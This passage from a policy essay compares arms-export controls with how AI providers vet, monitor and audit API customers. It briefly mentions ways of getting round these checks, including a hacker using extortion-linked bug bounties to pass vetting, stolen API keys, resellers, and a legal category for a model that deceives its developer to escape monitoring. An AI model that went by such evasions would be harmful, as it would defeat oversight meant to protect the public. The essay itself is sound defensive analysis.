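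Governments also have powers that companies lack. German prosecutors could take Heckler & Koch's employees to court, and the court could make the company give up €3.7 million. Anthropic can close an account and pass on what it knows, but it can't arrest a customer, search an office or demand the name behind a false identity. If arms exporters struggle even with the powers of a state, we might expect a company without them to do worse.

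These differences are real, but they are smaller than they seem for the violations that matter most here. An arms inspector can count rifles but can't tell from the count how soldiers used them. Someone reading a conversation about venom also has to work out the user's purpose, but has more evidence than the inspector.

A state also has less power outside its borders. Swiss inspectors in Jordan could not arrest anyone or insist on seeing every weapon, and the German courts punished nobody on the Mexican side. Abroad, an exporter depends largely on refusing further supply, much as an AI provider does.

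The comparison is most useful for understanding the relationship between supplier and customer. In both cases, the customer knows the true purpose and may have a reason to hide it, an intermediary can stand between the two, and the supplier may lose money by acting on what it finds. Because auditors have been able to examine the files, arms monitoring also has a long public record of what goes wrong. American officials often neglected problems that had already been reported, and a provider with complete logs can still neglect a flagged account.

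## Which lessons from arms control could strengthen API restrictions?

AI companies and lawmakers have already borrowed a good deal from arms control. OpenAI vets people who want fuller access to its models for cybersecurity, the European Union and California require reports of serious incidents, and Illinois will require outside audits. Most of these measures concern who gets access and how a model behaves. They do little to show how often providers catch abusive customers or whether those customers come back.

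### Vetting customers before supply

Before weapons leave the country, officials approve a particular item for a particular buyer and use. A trusted access programme works on the same principle. Anyone can use the ordinary model, but a customer who wants its full hacking or biology capabilities must first say who they are and what the work is for.

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for security specialists, in February 2026 with automated identity checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that the company then added more tiers for people who could show they defend computer systems. Individuals must pass a government ID check and know-your-customer screening, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

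In OpenAI's application form (*Trusted Access for Cyber の申請* in the Japanese version), organisations describe how they plan to use the models. They must also be willing to answer further questions from OpenAI, even after they get access. A buyer that accepts a Swiss inspection clause makes a similar commitment.

Since 1 September 2026, individual members have also needed a hardware-backed passkey, a sign-in credential tied to a physical device. Roughly like the lock on an armoury door, it helps keep unauthorised people out. The Russian espionage group that Anthropic investigated had a tool for stealing passwords saved in browsers, which would not capture a hardware passkey. But the passkey does not stop the authorised person from misusing the account.

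Members without a passkey drop to the standard level of access and can still use ChatGPT. American arms law has no such middle step for a government that substantially violates its agreement. The cut-off is so severe that officials have an incentive to call violations minor. A provider that can withdraw one capability without closing the account may be more willing to act on violations.

It is hard to say how well vetting works. OpenAI says on the form that it expects the checks to reduce the risk of misuse substantially when combined with its other safeguards, but not to prevent all misuse. Anthropic's September report included no hacking cases on Fable or Mythos, which is encouraging, but Fable was on general sale, so its safeguards may explain this more than vetting does.

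One of Anthropic's cases shows how an attacker might pass vetting. A hacker claimed to have collected bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report security flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the same hacker had broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, the hacker could have shown a reviewer real proof of defensive work.

Honest applicants can also fail to get access. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher at a large company described passing the identity check but still not getting into the programme. Support staff said they could not escalate the case. Anthropic's programme for security researchers had verified the same person immediately. This is one person's account, and the researcher suspected a bug. But when an arms exporter refuses a licence, somebody can reopen the file.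 A provider that relies on automated checks likewise needs staff who can overrule them.

### Making intermediaries answer for their customers

The State Department can refuse an arms export licence because of an unreliable broker or freight company, so American exporters have reason to choose their partners carefully.

An AI provider could impose similar requirements on the cloud companies and app makers that give others access to its models. They would have to know who their users are, attach a safety identifier to each user's requests and stop a blocked user from signing up again. OpenAI now only recommends these identifiers, but it could require them for access to its riskier models.

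Lawmakers have mostly not regulated intermediaries. According to a summary by METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to companies that train very large models. A reseller that has trained no models has no duties under these laws. A cloud company that trains its own models may have duties for those, but not for other developers' models that it serves.

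The EU's Code of Practice, which describes how developers can comply with the AI Act, goes a little further. Its signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, must tell the companies and people who use their models how to report serious incidents. This should bring in more leads, but it doesn't require cloud companies to find out who their customers are.

From 2027, New York will require a large privately held developer to list everyone who has owned at least 5% of it in the past five years, according to *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026). Anthropic will therefore have to tell the state more about its own owners than it knows about the owners of many of its resellers.

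The case of the virology platform is the best argument for placing duties on partners. After the ban, the platform's users could still reach Claude through partners that did not store conversations. If those partners had attached an identifier to each user, Anthropic could have asked them to cut off the platform's users without reading or storing anything those users wrote.

The argument is much weaker for unauthorised resellers. They already break their contracts, and most of those Zhang and colleagues found were anonymous, so another contractual duty would not deter them. A law could reach resellers in the country that passes it, but many operate from China and serve customers there.

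Even a named intermediary can be hard to supervise. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports on congressional hearings in early December about Nvidia chips and a company called Megaspeed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he had not known chips were being diverted to China through Megaspeed. Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged his earlier statement that he had "counted every one" of the chips Nvidia shipped there. Chips are physical objects with a known buyer, so they should be easier to track than API requests from a reseller's mixed pool of customers.

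Duties on partners would also have drawbacks. The chemistry tutor in the earlier example would have to keep better records on ten thousand students, and a small company may not protect those records well. Large cloud companies have enough bargaining power to refuse the duties.

### Sharing warnings between companies

The State Department's watch list covered about 295,000 entities in fiscal year 2025, up from about 241,000 the year before, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Officials made only 3,750 new entries in 2025, far fewer than the increase of about 54,000 entities. The difference may be due to names imported from other lists or to single entries that cover several entities.

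The list helps officials decide where to look. They reviewed over 170,000 matches in 2025 and began just over 390 checks. Even if every check came from a match, fewer than one match in 400 led to a check. Officials evidently cleared most matches easily, as one would expect with a list that includes common names and old suspicions.

AI companies already exchange some information about abusers, but each sees only the abuse on its own service. Zhipu moved some of its work to another American company's model when Fable's safeguards frustrated it. A quick warning could have helped that company recognise its new customer. Names would be of limited use in such a warning because a returning customer changes them first. Payment cards, relay servers and distinctive request patterns are harder to replace, though they also go out of date.

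Antitrust law makes companies cautious because competitors that discuss their customers and agree on whom to refuse can look like a cartel. In July 2026, four members of Congress, two from each party, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, a bill to protect this kind of cooperation.

*Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) describes a bill that would let companies share information in good faith if their only purpose was to prevent, investigate or mitigate an AI security risk. Companies could also agree to delay or limit the release of a high-risk model if they gave written notice first. The Attorney General could go to court to stop a company from abusing the bill's exemption. The sponsors modelled the bill on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which has covered warnings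 about hacking for a decade.

Supporters disagree slightly about what the bill would change. Tim Schnabel of the Law Reform Institute argues that uncertainty about antitrust law deters developers from working together. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group, says companies with legal protection would "lose the excuse for staying silent", which suggests the law may not be their only reason for silence. Anthropic has warned other companies about dating scams and virologists without the exemption. The bill would probably make sharing faster and more detailed, but a company could still keep quiet about an embarrassing case.

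The bigger risk is to people who end up on a shared list by mistake. The researcher OpenAI turned away could still use Anthropic's programme because the two companies decided separately. If Anthropic had automatically copied OpenAI's refusals, one error would have shut the researcher out of both. The senators' announcement describes guardrails against anti-competitive behaviour but mentions no way for a customer to correct a false report.

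Arms officials don't seem to correct their list very often. They modified 578 entries in 2025, down from 3,239 in 2024, while the list grew by more than a fifth. A shared AI list would need an expiry date on each entry and a record of who added it and why. It would also help if companies, like the State Department, treated a match as a reason to look more closely rather than to refuse.

### Deciding what to report, and when

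GAO found that American embassies had no clear instructions on which arms incidents to report, or when. AI laws now set deadlines, as METR's summary and Gluck's comparison show:

| Rules | Usual deadline | Urgent cases | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment; 10 days for a death | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
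| California | 15 days | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since January 2026 |
| New York | 72 hours | Same as California | From January 2027 |
| Illinois | 72 hours | Same as California | From January 2027 |

New York's rule best addresses the delays GAO found. Its 72-hour reporting deadline starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or earlier, once the developer knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that one has. The Defense Department officials who gathered facts for over a year before reporting an incident would probably have broken such a rule.

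Under the EU's code, a developer must send an update at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved. Within 60 days of the resolution, it must also submit a final report explaining the root cause. Regular updates would not have resolved the State Department's oldest cases, but they would have required someone to acknowledge each month that there had been no progress.

These rules are much less helpful on what counts as an incident, at least for misuse by customers. New York amended its law in March 2026 to bring it into line with California's, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*, and Gluck finds the two definitions of a critical safety incident identical. There are four kinds:

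- Somebody gains access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or alters them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, with death or injury as a result.
- A model deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased risk.

Only the second kind clearly covers a customer who misuses the model through an API, and its threshold is very high. A catastrophic risk means that a single incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The risk must also involve something like expert-level help with a biological weapon. The law excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025).

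Under this definition, Anthropic would probably not have had to report the influenza researcher or the virology platform, because no known harm followed. The Yemeni missile group would not count either. Stolen API keys would also not count, because they let a thief use a model but not obtain its weights. Anthropic chose to publish all of these cases, but another provider could legally have kept them private.

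The EU's categories are broader. The Malian surveillance platform might count as serious harm to fundamental rights if the authorities accepted that Claude had contributed to it. But a dangerous project that the provider stopped before it caused harm would still be hard to fit into the categories, because they list harms.

The FRONTIER Act, a US bill introduced in July 2026, could require developers to report some near misses. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office explains that the July version required large developers to report catastrophic risks arising from their models as well as actual incidents. That version also covered the theft of model weights, even if nobody was hurt. Trahan has since revised the bill.

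A definition can also be too broad. If it covered every banned account, Anthropic would have sent the authorities 11.4 million reports in six months, and the serious ones would have been very hard to find. A better rule might cover customers who got substantial help with a listed weapon, attacks using stolen keys, and the return of anyone banned for either. Those categories fairly closely match the purpose, security and transfer violations in American arms law.

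Reports also have to reach people who can use them. In California, the public can't obtain them through records requests, according to CalMatters (2025). The state shares them with legislators and the governor, possibly with alleged trade secrets removed. From 2027 it will also produce an annual report on them that doesn't name the companies. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed report on a failed safeguard could help attackers. But an outside auditor would need to see the individual cases, as GAO did.

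The fines are small for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York's rises to $3 million for repeat violations. Anthropic took in about $1 million every 12 minutes in the first nine months of 2026. The July version of the FRONTIER Act set fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, which would make a long delay expensive.

### Letting outsiders test enforcement

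No outsider has publicly audited an AI provider's bans the way GAO audited the handling of arms violations. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups complained in a letter to Senate leaders that, under voluntary transparency, companies decide how much to disclose. They asked for mandatory, independent audits.

Illinois is the only US jurisdiction that requires independent audits, according to Dunne (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, and the audits begin in 2028. The auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must not tie the auditor's payment to the findings.

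The Illinois audits will resemble a check on whether an end-user certificate is complete. METR points out that an auditor has to establish whether the developer wrote, published and followed its safety framework, but not whether its models are safe. A company could follow a weak framework perfectly and receive an excellent report. The audits wouldn't show how many banned customers had returned, but they would still be useful because a company that ignored its own promises would have to explain the deviation.

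The EU's code requires more substantive testing. Developers should normally use independent evaluators for each new frontier model, and at least every six months for their most capable ones. According to METR, the code also recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days of access before release. The European AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. However, the evaluators test what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold, not how the company handles abusive accounts.

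An outsider could measure enforcement in four ways:

| Question | Possible test | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| How many rule-breakers does the provider catch? | Testers open accounts and break the rules in harmless ways agreed beforehand | Real abusers may hide better |
| How many return after a ban? | The same testers try to get back in | They need new identities and payment cards |
| How many bans are mistaken? | Reviewers examine a random sample of bans | They have to read private conversations |
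| How much misuse goes unnoticed? | Reviewers examine a random sample of other customers | Misuse is rare, so the sample must be huge |

The first test needs few people. Suppose that 60 testers break the rules and the provider catches 45 of them within a month. The detection rate is 75%, and the 95% confidence interval for customers like these is about 63% to 84%. This estimate is rough, but a count of banned accounts can't provide a detection rate at all. The provider's enforcement staff should not know who the testers are, since they could otherwise catch all 60.

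Testers could also buy access from resellers, as Zhang and colleagues did, and send a distinctive but harmless sentence. The provider could then search its logs for that sentence to find the accounts the reseller was using. If testers repeated the purchase every week after a ban, they would learn how quickly the reseller replaced its accounts.

Anthropic's appeal figures leave the number of wrongful bans very uncertain, so reviewing a sample of bans would be just as informative. If reviewers examined 1,000 random bans and judged 30 to be mistakes, the estimated error rate would be 3%, with a 95% range of about 2.1% to 4.3%. Across 11.4 million bans, that would mean roughly 240,000 to 480,000 mistakes.

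Random sampling is a poor way to find unnoticed misuse. If 1 customer in 10,000 is harmful, reviewers would have to examine about 30,000 customers to have a 95% chance of including at least one who is. They would read the conversations of nearly 30,000 innocent people and might not recognise the harmful ones. The tests with planted rule-breakers therefore seem a better use of money, and they intrude on nobody's privacy.

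The three main bills before Congress in December could give outsiders the access they need, but their sponsors designed them mainly to control the release of dangerous models:

- **FRONTIER Act:** independent verifiers would assess developers. In the July version, the government would license the verifiers, and the largest developers would have to give them unredacted records at any time. Those records could include files on banned customers.
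- **MONITOR Act:** independent verifiers would assess models here too, and a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced one. Senator Schiff introduced the bill on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service.
- **SAFE AI Act:** government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before anyone used them.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, but note that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The sponsors are still collecting comments on the text, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). They could fairly easily add a requirement to publish detection, re-entry and wrongful-ban rates. Neither Trahan's summary of the July bill nor Hashim and colleagues' comparison mentions such a requirement.

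Outside auditors may arrive sooner than any of these laws. A White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The auditors' usefulness will depend on what the companies let them examine.

It also matters who pays the auditors. In Illinois the developer hires its own auditor, who presumably wants to be rehired the next year. American embassy officials face a similar conflict when they inspect a friendly army. The July version of the FRONTIER Act tried to address this by having GAO report annually on whether the verifiers were independent of the AI industry. Government evaluators, as in the SAFE AI Act, would not depend on the company for future contracts, though public officials can also neglect their work.

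### Who would lose access?

Stricter checks favour applicants with official documents. A volunteer-run clinic or an informal group of security researchers may not have the registration number that Anthropic asks organisations for. The burden would fall mostly on poorer countries if official records there are harder to obtain or for a foreign company to confirm.

Providers could reduce the problem by letting a recognised university or professional body vouch for applicants. But this would give some officials a valuable signature to sell, as the Latvian procurement chief did. A second reviewer and random checks on the people each institution recommends would make selling it riskier. Reserving the strictest checks for a short list of dangerous capabilities would also help, because anyone who failed those checks could still use the ordinary model.

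Displacement is harder to address. A customer who finds the checks too strict can switch to an open model, where shared warnings have no effect. The provider then loses both the customer and the evidence of what that customer is doing.

The usual reply is that a weaker model gives less help, as it apparently did for the influenza researcher. This is a good reason to restrict capabilities that open models lack, but a poor reason to require a passport for help with a phishing email that any model could write. Since open models are only months behind in hacking, a provider would have to review its list of restricted capabilities every few months and drop a check once people can get the same help from a downloadable model.
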